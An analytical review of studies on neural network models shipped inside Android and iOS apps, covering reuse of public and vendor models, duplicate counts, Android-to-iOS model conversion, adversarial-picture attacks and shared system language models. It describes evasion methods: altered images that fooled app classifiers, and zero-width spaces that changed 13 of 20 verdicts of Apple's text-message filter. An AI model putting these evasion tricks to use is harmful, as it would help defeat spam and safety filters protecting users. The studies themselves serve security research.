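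Some of the 42 app models that didn't closely match any of the 91 Hub models probably came from public models too. Of the 85 app models, 52 resembled another app model but only 43 resembled a Hub model, so at least nine resembled another app model and no Hub model. If the similar models were in different apps, either their developers used a common source that the researchers didn't check, or one developer copied from the other.

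Counting a matching structure as fine-tuning makes the figure of 43 too high, while the small reference set and strict matching make it too low. Including the missing encrypted models wouldn't change the 43, but would make it a smaller share of the total. The paper doesn't give enough information to tell which effect is largest, so 50.59% is best read as the share of unprotected, non-Google-framework image models whose design closely matched one of 91 public models.

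### The same method a year later

For *Smart App Attack*, Huang and Chen repeated the study on 63,112 Google Play apps. They found 1,345 TFLite models in 394 apps, nearly four times as many apps as before. They don't explain the increase, but 1,120 of the models (83%) were unmodified Google Mobile Vision models, and 280 of the apps contained only these. The other 225 models came from the remaining 114 apps.

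This time 56 of the 225 models (25%) closely matched a public one, half the proportion in the earlier study. Huang and Chen instead report that 53 of 114 apps (46.49%) had a fine-tuned model. This percentage is much higher than the share of models because an app counts fully even if only one of its several models matches.

The 2022 study probably included most of the matching apps from the first, so it isn't independent confirmation. The number of MobileNet V1 and V2 models rose from 21 to 24 and the number of DeepLabv3 models from 7 to 17, but the counts for the other five base models stayed at nine, two, two, one and one. A fresh sample would be unlikely to reproduce five counts exactly. The second study does show, however, that reuse of DeepLabv3, which people use to blur or replace backgrounds, was more common than the first count suggested.

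Huang and Chen also changed the structural formula. The new one uses the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one list of layers into the other:

structural similarity = (total layers − distance) ÷ total layers

For the fruit app, one replacement turns the public network into the new one, so the score is (20 − 1) ÷ 20, or 0.95, compared with 0.9 under the old formula. Two ten-layer networks with nothing in common would need ten replacements and score 0.5, although Huang and Chen give the range as 0 to 1. If the threshold stayed at 80%, two ten-layer networks could differ in four layers and still count as similar, while the old formula allowed only two. Some software counts a replacement as two edits, a deletion and an insertion, and then the old and new formulas always give the same score. Huang and Chen don't say which method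 they used, so the 43 and the 56 may come from tests of different strictness.

### What became of TensorFlow Hub

Repeating the comparison now would require a different reference set, because the Hub no longer exists as a separate site. Google made the Hub's models available through Kaggle, its community site for data science, in March 2023. TensorFlow then announced that from 15 November that year, links to the Hub would redirect to the matching pages on Kaggle Models, which also accepts models made with other frameworks. Existing code could still download the old models from Kaggle. TensorFlow's *Models & datasets* page now lists Kaggle Models as the place to find trained models and doesn't mention the Hub.

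Google deleted the Hub models that hadn't moved as of 18 March 2024, according to a notice from the Hub's code repository, copied on the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms. Huang and colleagues published their code and detailed results, so others can check their calculations. To run the comparison again, others would first have to establish which of the 91 models are still available in the same versions.

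## Counting identical files and shared weights in 16,000 popular apps, 2020 to 2021

Researchers can look for reuse without a list of public models by comparing the models inside apps with each other. Almeida, Laskaridis and colleagues (2021) did this for the most popular free apps on Google Play in *Smart at what cost?*. The researchers, from Samsung's AI centre in Cambridge and the University of Cambridge, mainly studied how fast app models run and how much battery they use, but they also counted duplicates.

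They downloaded up to 500 top free apps in each category on 14 February 2020 and again on 4 April 2021, using a British account and a Samsung S10. The second snapshot has 16,653 apps, about 0.6% of the 2.9 million then in the store. These are the apps most people have on their phones, so a weakness they share would affect more people than one in the less popular apps that Huang and colleagues also searched.

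### Finding the models

Almeida and colleagues built a tool, gaugeNN, that unpacked each app along with any extra files Google Play delivers with it. The tool compared file names with a list of 69 entries, each pairing one of 18 frameworks with a file extension it usually uses. Some extensions appear several times, such as .pb, which is listed for six frameworks. Because a file ending in .pb or .bin could hold almost anything, gaugeNN then looked inside each candidate for a framework's signature, such as the text "TFL3" at a fixed position in a TFLite file.

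An encrypted model has no readable signature, so gaugeNN discarded it. The list of formats also omitted the private formats of vendors such as SenseTime, whose face models Sun and colleagues had found in dozens of apps. To see how many apps they were missing, the researchers searched the apps' code for traces of frameworks, as Xu and colleagues had done. In the 2021 snapshot, 342 of the 377 apps with a framework (90.7%) had at least one readable model.

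This is closer to the 74% of Google Play apps that Sun found had unprotected models than to the 41% across all stores that *NeuroDeX* (2025) still cites. Almeida and colleagues counted an app as readable if they could open at least one of its models, so some of the 342 apps may also contain encrypted models.

The tool could not detect models that Google Play Services keeps outside the app. According to Google's current documentation, ML Kit also downloads its models for translation, handwriting and picking out details such as addresses only when the app needs them. If ML Kit worked the same way in 2021, that would help explain why gaugeNN found just one translation model. Another 524 apps called a Google or Amazon service that runs the model on a server. Apps that use the same service may well share a model too, but counting the files in apps cannot show whether they do.

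Two checks suggest that every user of an app gets the same model. The researchers downloaded the apps again while posing as a Samsung phone three Android generations older, and found no sign of models tailored to the device. They also found no app that continued training its model on the phone.

### Growth between the snapshots

The table gives the results for both dates. Almeida and colleagues describe them as a doubling in 12 months, but the dates are nearly 14 months apart.

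| | February 2020 | April 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Apps downloaded | 16,964 | 16,653 |
| Apps with a framework | 236 (1.4%) | 377 (2.3%) |
| Apps with readable models | 165 (1.0%) | 342 (2.1%) |
| Models | 821 | 1,666 |
| Unique models | 129 (15.7%) | 318 (19.1%) |

The number of models per app stayed at about five, so the total doubled because more apps had models the tool could read. Part of that increase came from a rise in the share of apps with a framework in which the researchers could open a model, from 70% in 2020 to 91% in 2021. The number of apps with a framework grew by 60%, which is probably a better estimate of how fast developers adopted on-device models.

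The same caution applies to longer comparisons. Almeida and colleagues report 1,666 models, more than nine times the 176 that Xu and colleagues extracted in 2018, but Xu's team extracted models from only a third of the apps they identified. The framework counts are easier to compare, because both teams took up to 500 apps per category and searched the code in the same way. Xu's team found 211 apps in September 2018. The number rose by only 12% in the 17 months to February 2020, then much faster.

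TFLite accounted for about nine-tenths of the additional models, and by 2021 it made up 86% of the total. Most of the rest (176 models) used the format of Caffe, a framework its makers had replaced in 2017. Communication apps gained the most models. Finance apps also gained many, often for checking faces and identity cards. The researchers suggest that the pandemic moved such checks from bank branches to phones.

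### What the models did

Three of the researchers worked out each model's task from its name, its layers and the shape of its inputs and outputs, and settled disagreements by majority vote. They identified the task for 1,531 of the 1,666 models. Of these, 1,495 processed images (89.7% of all 1,666), 17 processed text, 15 processed sound and 4 used motion sensors.

Detecting objects was by far the most common task, with 788 models, followed by detecting faces (197), tracing the contours of faces and other shapes (192) and reading text (185). Only seven models classified images, while 14 did the similar task of recognising objects and five detected nudity. Apps like the mole checker and the fruit checker, whose developers retrain the last layer of a public classifier, must therefore have been rare among the most popular apps, unless many of their models were among the 135 whose task the researchers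 couldn't identify.

### Four-fifths of the models were copies

Almeida and colleagues computed a file hash for every model and its weights, and found that 318 of the 1,666 models (19.1%) were unique. They later describe the other 80.9% as "shared across two or more applications".

The two statements match only if "unique" means that a model appears once in the whole collection. The word could also refer to the different files left after removing repeats. Suppose ten apps have one model each, and eight of those models are identical. Removing repeats leaves three files, or 30% of the ten, but 80% of the models are shared, not 70%. If the 318 are the files left after removing repeats, more than 80.9% of the models had an identical copy in the collection. Some copies might be in the same app or in two apps from one company, though. Google's Gallery Go and its Arts & Culture app, for example,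 both had a detector of the same design.

A separate count gives a similar share. *Automation Slicing and Testing for in-App Deep Learning Models* (2022) found 3,845 models in roughly 15,000 of the most popular apps, about 5,000 from each of several stores. After duplicates were removed, 800 models (20.8%) remained. The paper gives no collection date. It attributes the repeats to open-source models and to SDKs from companies such as SenseTime and ByteDance. About 80% of the models in private formats handled faces and bodies.

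The models that gaugeNN could not open may repeat less often than the ones it could. Almeida and colleagues cite Sun's study as a reason to think the unopened models were not very different, but in that study three-quarters of the protected models on Google Play appeared in only one app. Including the unopened models would probably raise the 19.1%, though it might not rise by much because only 35 apps were entirely unreadable.

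### One vendor's detector, many times over

Only 342 apps contained models, so the apps with object detectors had more than two each on average, and the 788 detectors can't represent 788 separate choices.

One possible explanation is that a single software package put four object detectors, one face detector and one contour model into each app. That would roughly fit the counts of 788 object detectors, exactly four times the 197 face detectors, and 192 contour models. Almeida and colleagues don't mention this possibility.

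ML Kit, which Google built to replace Mobile Vision, is the most likely candidate. Its face-detection SDK also traces facial contours. According to Google's instructions, a developer can put the SDK's models inside an app by adding one line to the app's build file. That line adds several models. In a mid-2020 question titled *download mlkit face detection models at runtime*, a developer named Luke described finding a folder of files in four formats, two of them with the TFLite extensions .tflite and .tfl. Leaving the files out made his app about 16 megabytes smaller. A face-detection network can have the same design as a general object detector, so researchers labelling it by its layers and outputs could easily have put it in the object category.

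Huang and Chen's 2022 figures also fit this explanation. They found 1,120 unmodified Mobile Vision models and 280 apps that contained no other models, which is exactly four per app if the remaining 114 apps had none of them. The earlier study fits less well because Huang and colleagues traced 182 models to Mobile Vision, which is not a multiple of four.

None of this proves that all 788 came from Google. The exact ratio even looks a little too neat, because it would mean that no app in the collection had any other object detector that the researchers recognised. Perhaps a few did, and the number of apps with the package was slightly below 197. But if the package accounts for nearly all the models in the three categories, then:

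- more than half of the apps with models (197 of 342) contained it;
- it supplied about 1,177 of the 1,666 models, or 71%;
- about 312 of the other 489 models, or 64%, were unique.

The 64% assumes that every app had the same six files, but apps would have had different versions of the package, and *Automation Slicing* reports that vendors change their models between versions. Allowing for three versions of each file lowers it only to about 61%, so most of the models outside this package were unique. The 19.1% comes from a collection in which one supplier's files repeat hundreds of times and most other files repeat rarely, if at all.

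Most of the repeated files that Almeida and colleagues found therefore probably come from developers adding a face-detection feature and getting Google's models with it. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps*, published in 2025, repeats a popular explanation, that one model may appear in several apps because many developers use open-source models from TensorFlow Hub. Some certainly do, but that probably doesn't explain most of the repeats in this collection.

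### Which public designs recur

Almeida and colleagues report that FSSD, a network that finds and labels objects in a single pass over the picture, was the most popular design for object detection. BlazeFace, a small face detector from Google, was also very common. MobileNet was the most popular design across all tasks, as the basis for networks that detect objects, separate a picture into regions, estimate poses or classify images. One file was named hair_segmentation_mobilenet.tflite.

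The researchers don't give a count for any of the three. If most of the object detectors came from one package, FSSD was popular because Google chose to use it, which may also explain some of MobileNet's popularity. They described the models' designs and did not compare any weights with the published ones.

### Looking for shared layers

Retraining a model changes its file hash, so Almeida and colleagues also hashed each layer separately. A layer's hash stays the same if the developer froze that layer. After excluding duplicates, they found that 9.02% of the remaining models shared at least 20% of their weights with another model, and that 4.2% differed from another model in no more than three layers, as they would if a developer had retrained only the end of the network.

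The researchers give only percentages. The table converts them into approximate numbers of models.

| | Share of the 318 unique models | Approximate number | Share of all 1,666 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 20% of weights in common with another model | 9.02% | 29 | 1.7% |
| At most three layers different from another model | 4.2% | 13 | 0.8% |

These percentages can't be exact shares of 318 models. Twenty-nine models would be 9.12% and 28 would be 8.81%, and no whole number of models gives 4.2%. The smallest total that fits both percentages is 377, with 34 and 16 models. That is also the number of apps with a framework, so the percentages may be based on the wrong total, or the match may be a coincidence. Either way, only about 30 models shared a substantial part of their weights with another model without being identical to it.

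The number of developers who fine-tuned a public model could be even smaller. When two models share weights, both are counted, so the 29 models might form only 14 or 15 related groups, and one model in each group could be the unmodified public base. Models from two versions of a vendor's SDK would also share weights if the vendor had retrained only a few layers between releases, as would two models that one company had built on its own private backbone.

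### Whether fine-tuning was "common"

The study by Almeida and colleagues has stronger evidence that developers ship someone else's model unchanged than that they take a widely available pretrained model and train only its last layers. The study calls the second practice "common", but its percentages don't support this. By its test, more than 90% of the unique models were unrelated to any other model in the collection, and about 13 models in 342 apps had the nearly complete overlap that retraining the last layers would produce.

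The test compared app models only with each other, so it would miss many fine-tuned models, and the low percentages don't show that fine-tuning was rare. Suppose the developer of a plant app froze a public MobileNet and trained a new final layer. If no other popular app contained that MobileNet or anything derived from it, the plant model would have no match, even though more than 99% of its weights were public. Huang and colleagues had a set of public models to compare with, and they found a close match in design for half of the app models that didn't come from Google's framework.

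The test would miss other fine-tuned models even if related models were in the collection. Layer hashes match only when the weights are identical, so training every layer or rounding the weights would hide the match, and about a fifth of the models stored their weights as 8-bit integers. Three apps each contained the same model in two file formats, and the two versions would have different file hashes.

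The 20% threshold could also hide partial copies. In a MobileNet, the later layers hold most of the weights. A developer who followed the second stage of TensorFlow's tutorial would leave nearly two-thirds of the layers unchanged but a much smaller share of the weights, possibly less than 20%. Two apps made this way would still process a picture identically in the early layers.

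## Models in iOS apps and in the Android versions of the same apps, 2023

The counts so far all come from Android, because iPhone apps are harder to collect and open. Apple encrypts both free and paid apps, while Google encrypts only paid ones, according to *Goodbye Tracking?* (2022). *Are iPhones Really Better for Privacy?* (2021) adds that breaking Apple's copy protection may be illegal in some countries, and that researchers had no public tool for downloading iPhone apps in bulk at the time. Research on iOS still lagged behind Android research in 2026, according to *Taking a Bite Out of the Forbidden Fruit* (2026), a study of Iranian app stores.

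Hu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps*, describe their study as the first systematic one of models inside iPhone apps. Three of the five researchers also carried out the 2021 comparison with TensorFlow Hub. The team wrote a script that downloaded free apps as an ordinary user would, then unpacked each app and searched the non-code files, where developers usually keep their models. They stopped collecting apps on 30 September 2022.

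### 2,907 apps, chosen in three ways

Few apps contain models, so the researchers did not rely on the popularity charts alone.

| How the researchers found the apps | Apps | Apps with models |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated free apps in 25 categories | 2,312 | 190 (8%) |
| Store searches for 16 features that often use a neural network, such as barcode scanning | 205 | 40 (20%) |
| iPhone versions of Android apps that contain models | 390 | 104 (27%) |
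| Total | 2,907 | 334 (11%) |

The researchers looked for apps likely to have on-device models, so the total of 11% doesn't measure how common such models are. The 8% for top-rated apps is a better estimate, but it can't be compared directly with the 2.1% that Almeida and colleagues found on Google Play in April 2021. They took up to 500 apps per category, while this sample has about 92, and the most popular apps are more likely to use neural networks.

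In the last group, every Android version contained a model, but the researchers found one in only about a quarter of the iPhone versions. Some of the rest may have contained models that the search missed because they were hidden or compiled into the app's code. Others may have used models that come with iOS and leave no file in the app.

The 334 apps contained 1,883 models that ran when the researchers gave them random data. Half of the apps had at most two models, but a few photo and video editors had dozens. Facetune2 had 160, Gradient 95 and Video Star 51, together 16% of all the models. Percentages of models therefore depend heavily on a few editing apps. The apps were mostly unrelated, since 297 developers made them. Google made the most, with ten.

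### Frameworks and tasks

Hu and colleagues identified the framework for 1,744 of the models. Core ML, Apple's own format, was the most common, with 638 models (37%). Google's TFLite had 400 (23%) and its TensorFlow had 335 (19%), so Google's formats together outnumbered Apple's in the iOS apps.

Hu's team reports 789 TensorFlow models and 342 TFLite models out of 1,642 in the Android versions of the same apps. TFLite accounted for 86% of the models in Almeida's 2021 study, so Hu's team may have swapped the two counts.

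Core ML's share has probably also changed since 2022. Apple's *What’s new in AI & machine learning* presents a new framework, Core AI, as the best way for developers to run their own models on Apple devices.

The researchers then worked out the purpose of each of the 420 models in a random sample of 68 apps. Of these models, 332 (79%) processed images or video. The most common uses were retouching photographs (68 models), detecting objects (48), classifying images (46) and detecting faces (39). Only 23 models processed text, and 20 of those only identified its language.

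Image classifiers were much more common here, at 11%, than in Almeida's collection, where the researchers recognised only seven among more than 1,500 models. Classification is the standard case for retraining the last layer of a public network, so iPhone apps may contain more examples of this kind of reuse. But image classification was one of the features the researchers in this study searched the store for, which would have raised the percentage.

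### No count of models from public bases

Hu and colleagues compared models with those on TensorFlow Hub, using the same 80% threshold as the 2021 study, but only to work out what each model was for. For example, a network built like YOLO, a well-known family of object detectors, probably detects objects. They did not report how many models matched or how many iOS models came from a public base.

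The paper cites the 2021 study's doubtful figure of over 60%, but that figure is for Android apps. The paper doesn't report how many of the 1,883 models were copies of each other, so there is no iOS equivalent of Almeida's finding that 19.1% of models were unique.

The paper contains some indirect evidence that apps reuse public models. Its table of example models includes one from the photo enhancer EnhanceFox whose name begins with "RealESRGANv2", after an open-source network for sharpening pictures. Sticker Maker Studio has a file called deeplabv3_mnv2_pascal_trainval, a name that describes DeepLabv3 with a MobileNetV2 backbone, trained on the public Pascal image collection. A file name is weak evidence, since a developer could keep it and retrain every weight, but both names match public designs.

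Other model names recur in apps from different companies. A parcel tracker (AfterShip), a staff-scheduling app (Homebase) and a ticket seller (TickPick) each had a text-reading model called SSDOcr. The shopping app adidas CONFIRMED and the perfume service Scentbird each had a model called FindFour. A shared ready-made package, perhaps one that reads payment cards, is a more likely explanation than coincidence, although the researchers did not compare the files.

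The models' sizes limit how many could be full copies of a large public network. The 1,883 models averaged 0.45 megabytes, or about 850 megabytes in total. At most 90 of them, or 5%, could be copies of the 9.4-megabyte MobileNetV2 backbone, even if the others took up no space. Copies with weights rounded to 8 bits are about a quarter of the size, so there could be up to about 360 of those. Narrower versions of MobileNet would also fit these sizes, as they would Xu's 2018 measurements.

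### Whether one app has the same model on both systems

Hu and colleagues compared the models in the Android and iPhone versions of each of the 334 apps and found that the two versions seldom used the same model.

| What the Android version contained | App pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The same models as the iPhone version | 22 | 6.6% |
| Some of the same models | 21 | 6.3% |
| Only different models | 125 | 37.4% |
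| No on-device models | 68 | 20.4% |
| Not reported | 98 | 29.3% |

Only 43 of the 334 pairs (13%) had a model in common. The researchers give four counts that add up to 236 pairs and don't explain the other 98. Without those 98, the share is 18%.

Of the 1,883 iOS models, 332 (17.6%) had an exact match in the Android version of the same app. Of these, 270 were in the same format on both systems. The other 62 were TFLite models on Android and Core ML models on iOS, so the developers had evidently converted them.

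If all the matches were in the 43 pairs, the pairs averaged nearly eight matches each, well above the average number of models per app. A few apps with many models probably account for much of the 17.6%.

Hu's team counted two models as the same only if all their layers and weights were identical. They believed that outsiders could read a Core ML model's structure but not its weights, so they converted the Android model to Core ML and compared the results. Where the conversion failed, they gave both models the same input and required exactly the same output. Core ML weights are sometimes readable, however. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) found readable weights in 368 of 1,137 Core ML files and bundles from Apple's own systems.

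Requiring identical outputs can exclude copies of the same model. For *CLAID* (2023), a software framework for health apps, researchers ran the same cough-detection models on Android and iOS. Of 400 outputs, 219 differed slightly between the two, although both devices counted the same number of coughs. The requirement also excludes updated versions of a model. The bird guide Merlin had geo_v17 on Android and geo_v18 on the iPhone, which look like two releases of one model. The real number of closely related pairs is therefore probably higher than 332.

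### Why the two versions differ

To find out what replaced the iOS models, three professional app developers examined 62 of the pairs, leaving out the 22 with identical models. They traced 226 iOS models to the corresponding features on Android.

| What they found in the Android version | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A different on-device model for the same task | 58 | 25.7% |
| No such feature | 55 | 24.3% |
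| The same model | 45 | 19.9% |
| A model on a server | 34 | 15.0% |
| A disguised or encrypted model | 24 | 10.6% |
| Unknown | 10 | 4.4% |

Hu and colleagues attribute most of the differences to convenience, since small teams in particular tend to use whatever is easiest on each system. The language-exchange app Hello Pal, for example, detected faces with SenseTime's SDK on the iPhone and Google's software on Android. The researchers also note that companies often have separate teams for the two versions, which could explain why minor features appear in only one. Developers used the same model in both versions mainly when they had made it for their own product and the app depended on it. TikTok had the same models for detecting faces and estimating age on both systems.

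These explanations are plausible but inferred from the files. The three developers who examined the apps had not built them, and the researchers did not interview the people who had.

Some of the 24 disguised models could be copies of the iPhone ones. If all of them were, the share of models in common would rise from 20% to 31%.

The figure for models on servers is also doubtful. The researchers treated an Android app as using a server if it included packages such as play-services-mlkit-text-recognition, which is part of ML Kit and uses an on-device model from Google Play Services. At least some of the 34 models were therefore probably replaced by on-device models that many Android apps share. Some of the 68 Android versions listed as having no models may also use these shared models.

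### An attack on ten Core ML models

The last part of the study tested whether the iPhone version of a model has the same weaknesses as the Android version. Hu and colleagues chose ten Core ML models from nine apps, including PayPal, HP Smart and Merlin. All ten worked on images, and each had a counterpart in the Android app whose weights the researchers could read. The researchers altered pictures to fool each Android model, then gave the same pictures to the matching iPhone model.

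The researchers tried ten attack methods on each model. An attempt counted as a success if the model misclassified the altered picture and three doctoral students judged the change too subtle to notice. The paper mentions both 10 and 20 pictures per model, but every reported rate is a multiple of 10%, which suggests ten. That would make 100 attempts per model, all based on the same ten pictures.

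The detailed results give an average success rate of 70% for the iPhone models and 72% for their Android counterparts. The introduction gives 75%, but none of the overall averages matches that, so 70% is the better figure. Averages for individual iPhone models ranged from 64% for HP Smart's document classifier to 81% for a model in Gradient that guesses a person's gender.

The small gap between the two systems is more informative than the success rate. In 82 of the 100 combinations of model and attack method, the same number of pictures fooled the Android and iPhone models. In the other 18, slightly fewer pictures fooled the iPhone model. If every picture that fooled an iPhone model also fooled its Android counterpart, about 97% of the successful pictures worked on both systems.

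One would expect this if conversion barely changes a model. In *An Empirical Study of Challenges in Converting Deep Learning Models* (2022), researchers trained five well-known networks and converted them to Core ML. Accuracy changed by no more than 0.03 percentage points, and the converted networks were generally about as easy to fool as the originals.

### Two versions of one product and two unrelated products

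For comparison, Hu and colleagues repeated the attack using the public model on TensorFlow Hub that most resembled each app's model. They could do this for eight of the ten, because the other two had no Hub model with at least 80% of the same structure. Pictures altered to fool the public model fooled the iPhone model 34% of the time, about half the rate for pictures made with the Android counterpart. The 34% is more relevant to unrelated apps, because two apps built on the same public base have less in common than two versions of one app. However, it measures how well an attack carries over from a public model to an app. The researchers did not test pictures made for one company's app on another company's app.

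The test included Merlin, Seek by iNaturalist and Smart Bird ID, which identify wildlife and come from different developers. Giving Merlin's altered pictures to the other two would have shown whether one picture can fool several unrelated apps.

Some of the success may also have had little to do with shared weaknesses. Clipping-Aware Noise was the most effective method, with an average success rate of 84% on the iPhone models. The usual version adds random noise to a picture, and a network that noise confuses easily will fail whether or not it resembles the network used to prepare the picture. The study included no unrelated networks, so it does not show how often that happens. The researchers also set the strength of each attack to the value that worked best in the experiment, which tends to raise success rates.

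The attack applies to few models. Hu and colleagues give the share as 17.6% of the iOS models, but that includes the 270 models that were in the same format on both systems. Only the 62 converted models are known to be Core ML models with a matching Android version that outsiders can read. They make up 10% of the Core ML models and 3% of all the iOS models.

The researchers also tried altered pictures in two of the apps themselves. Gradient labelled a man as a woman, and Smart Bird ID mistook an Australian magpie for a satin bowerbird. The researchers supplied both pictures on their own phone and did not test attacks from a distance.

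When the Android and iOS versions of an app have the same weakness, one company is responsible for both and can replace both models. If the FindFour files in adidas CONFIRMED and Scentbird are identical, an altered picture that works against one app would probably work against the other as reliably as it did between Android and iOS. Two unrelated companies would then have the same weakness, and each might not know that the other was affected.

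## Apps that share one model supplied by the phone's maker

In the studies covered so far, researchers counted model files inside apps. An app can also send its input to a model that is part of the phone's operating system and get an answer back, so the app contains no model file for researchers to find. All the apps that do this on one phone depend on the same weights, even if the apps are unrelated. Apple and Google both now offer developers a language model, a network that writes text in response to other text (the prompt), in this way.

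### Apple's shared language model

According to Apple's *SystemLanguageModel* documentation, apps on iOS, iPadOS, macOS and visionOS 26 or later can call the on-device model behind Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features. The developer writes the prompt and Apple supplies everything else. An app must first check that the model is available, because the model runs only on devices and in regions that support Apple Intelligence, and a phone may still be downloading it. Apple's sample code shows a different screen when the model is unavailable.

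The documentation does not state how many apps use the model, but Apple (2025) named some early adopters. CellWalk, a biology app, uses it to explain scientific terms, and Wakeout! uses it to choose exercise videos for a movement break. The apps do unrelated jobs, and researchers comparing their files would find no shared model.

Until 2026, each version of Apple's system had one such model for all supported devices, as an Apple designer confirmed in a developer forum thread, *Foundation Model Variation within the same iOS different hardware*. In June 2026 Apple announced two on-device models for iOS 27. AFM 3 Core has 3 billion weights. AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion, but uses only 1 to 4 billion of them at a time. The iPhone Air, iPhone 17 Pro and iPhone 17 Pro Max run the larger model, as do some iPads and Macs with at least 12 gigabytes of memory. The iPhone 15 Pro and the other iPhones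 from the iPhone 16 onwards run the smaller one.

The larger model doesn't fit in a phone's working memory, so the phone keeps it in storage and loads parts of it. For each prompt, a small block of the network selects which groups of weights, called experts, to load, and it selects again periodically while the model generates text. A large share of the loaded weights never changes. Two apps on one phone can therefore run partly different weights, even though they call the same model.

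In the forum thread *Foundation Models tool-calling differs significantly between iPhone 16 and iPhone 17 Pro*, a developer describes running the same 50 tasks through the same app on an iPhone 16 and an iPhone 17 Pro Max, both with a test version of iOS 27. The model could call a tool, a function in the app that returns information. The iPhone 16 completed 30 tasks and made 222 tool calls, while the iPhone 17 Pro Max completed 49 and made 67. An Apple designer replied that the phones run different models and suggested writing a separate prompt for each.

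This evidence comes from one app and unfinished software, but the same prompt worked well on one model and badly on the other. An input crafted to mislead one model might likewise not mislead the other. The models are not independent, though, because Apple reports that all its latest models had a "common initial foundation" before it specialised them. It does not say how much of that foundation remains in each.

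### Adapters

Developers who want the shared model to behave differently in their app usually add an adapter, a small set of extra weights that works alongside the frozen base model. Apple and Google both use a kind called LoRA (low-rank adaptation).

Suppose one layer multiplies its input *x* by a table of weights *W*. With an adapter, the layer's output becomes

*Wx* + *BAx*

where *A* and *B* are two much thinner tables, and training changes only those two. If *W* has 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns, it holds 4 million numbers. If *A* has 16 rows and 2,000 columns, and *B* has 2,000 rows and 16 columns, they hold 64,000 between them, or 1.6% as many.

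The cat-and-dog classifier in TensorFlow's tutorial had a new final layer on top of unchanged features. An adapter changes more of the network, because its tables sit throughout it and alter the numbers passed from one layer to the next. Two apps with different adapters share the same base weights but compute different features, so an input that causes an error in the base model might not cause one in both apps.

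For iOS 26, Apple let developers train their own adapters. According to Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* page, each one takes up about 160 megabytes. If each weight uses two bytes, an adapter has about 80 million weights, less than 3% as many as the 3-billion-weight base. Apple suggested training on 100 to 1,000 examples for a simple task and more than 5,000 for a complex one. An adapter worked with only one version of the base, so developers had to train a new one whenever Apple changed the model.

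Apple no longer supports adapters as of OS 27, according to its reply to a developer in the forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit*. In another thread, *Download link broken for Foundation Models Adaptor Training Toolkit*, Apple pointed to Core AI, its framework for running developers' own models. On iOS 27, two apps that call the system model on the same type of phone therefore differ mainly in their prompts and tools, which makes them more alike than two apps with their own adapters on iOS 26. Developers who need more control can go back to putting a separate model in each app.

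### Google's Gemini Nano

Google's shared model for Android is Gemini Nano. According to Google's *Gemini Nano* documentation, it runs in AICore, a system service that also keeps it up to date. Most developers use it through ML Kit, the SDK that also supplies Google's face detector. ML Kit now includes ready-made functions, such as summarising text, that run on Gemini Nano.

According to InfoQ (2025), Google builds each function by adding a small adapter to Gemini Nano, then fixed settings that include the prompt and the temperature, which controls how random the output is. Google trains these adapters itself where its tests show a need, so that a function works equally well on different versions of Gemini Nano (Android Developers Blog, 2025).

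Each adapter therefore belongs to a function, not an app. Two unrelated apps that summarise text on the same phone use the same base model, adapter and prompt from Google, and differ only in the text to summarise. This match is as close as when apps have the same model copied inside an SDK, and closer than in any other arrangement so far. Developers can avoid it by writing their own prompts through a separate ML Kit function, but *Less Is More* notes that in early 2026 this function was still a test version and gave them no control over the temperature.

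The same paper includes Google's list of the devices on which that function worked on 5 May 2026. It has 57 phone and tablet models from 11 brands, including Samsung, Xiaomi and OnePlus. Of these, 31 had version 2 of Gemini Nano and 26 had version 3. Most were expensive recent phones, and other devices had no slower version to fall back on. Because Google supplies the model to many manufacturers, a flaw in it would affect more than one brand. The list does not show how many people own these devices or how many apps use the model.

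Researchers could estimate how many apps use the shared models by searching app code for calls to them, as Almeida and colleagues did for cloud services. On Apple's systems, this would now produce too high a count. According to Apple's *Foundation Models updates*, since June 2026 developers have been able to use the framework that calls the shared model to call other models too, including ones on a server or inside the app.

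### A census of Apple's own system models

Apple's systems also contain hundreds of smaller models for jobs such as filtering text messages, predicting when to finish charging the battery and ranking search results. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang and colleagues collected 1,137 Core ML files and folders from six system images (the files Apple publishes for installing its systems), an iPhone X and a virtual iPhone running iOS 26.1.

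These models belong to Apple's systems and did not come with an app, so the 1,137 can't be added to the numbers in the previous sections or compared with them. Other companies' apps use some of them indirectly, for example when an app uses Apple's software to read text in a picture, but the census does not record which apps do this.

The total also counts many models more than once. It combines 463 items from the virtual iPhone, 253 from iPadOS 26.0.1 and 248 from iOS 26.0, and Apple puts many of the same models in all three. The 320 model files that the researchers listed on the virtual iPhone are a better guide to the number on one device.

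Agyemang's team used these repeats to check whether Apple uses the same file on different products. All 22 iPadOS models in one of Core ML's formats were byte-for-byte identical to the iOS versions, but they make up only about 9% of the iPadOS items. The team also compared all 102 Apple TV items with those from the other systems.

| Apple TV item compared with Apple's other systems | Number | Share |
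|---|---|---|
| Identical byte for byte | 53 | 52% |
| Same descriptive data, but not the same bytes | 33 | 32% |
| Same name only | 6 | 6% |
| Found only on Apple TV | 10 | 10% |

Agyemang and colleagues combine the first two rows and report that 86 of the 102 have an identical counterpart. A stricter count gives 53. At least three of the items counted as matching only by name have the same weights as their counterparts and differ only in an internal label.

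The researchers conclude from these matches that a defect "transfers across every platform sharing the artifact's bytes". This is almost certainly true of the model's answers, apart from small rounding differences between devices. The consequences may still vary, because other software decides what to do with the answers.

The researchers tested a text-message filter for Indian English by inserting zero-width spaces, characters that take up no room on the screen, between the letters of 20 messages. The filter had classified all 20 correctly before, but it classified 13 differently with the spaces added. The results were the same for the copies from iOS, iPadOS and the virtual iPhone. However, the researchers appear to have run all three copies in Apple's desktop tools, so the test confirms that the files are identical but does not show that one message would change the filter's answer on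 both a physical iPhone and a physical iPad.

A hand-gesture recognition model is better evidence of a fault that appears on several products. Any program that loaded the model crashed on an iPad, on the virtual iPhone and on a Mac running macOS 27. The cause was partly in Apple's loading software, which read past the end of the model's weights. Apple reproduced the crash but did not consider it a security problem, because a program that loads the model crashes only itself. The researchers agreed, and in their tests they did not see the crash affect the system's own photo and video analysis.

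The message filters were the same across devices but differed by language. Apple has separate filters for Indian English, Brazilian Portuguese and American English, and the American one has a different design. A message that gets past one filter may therefore not get past another.

### Language models that developers choose

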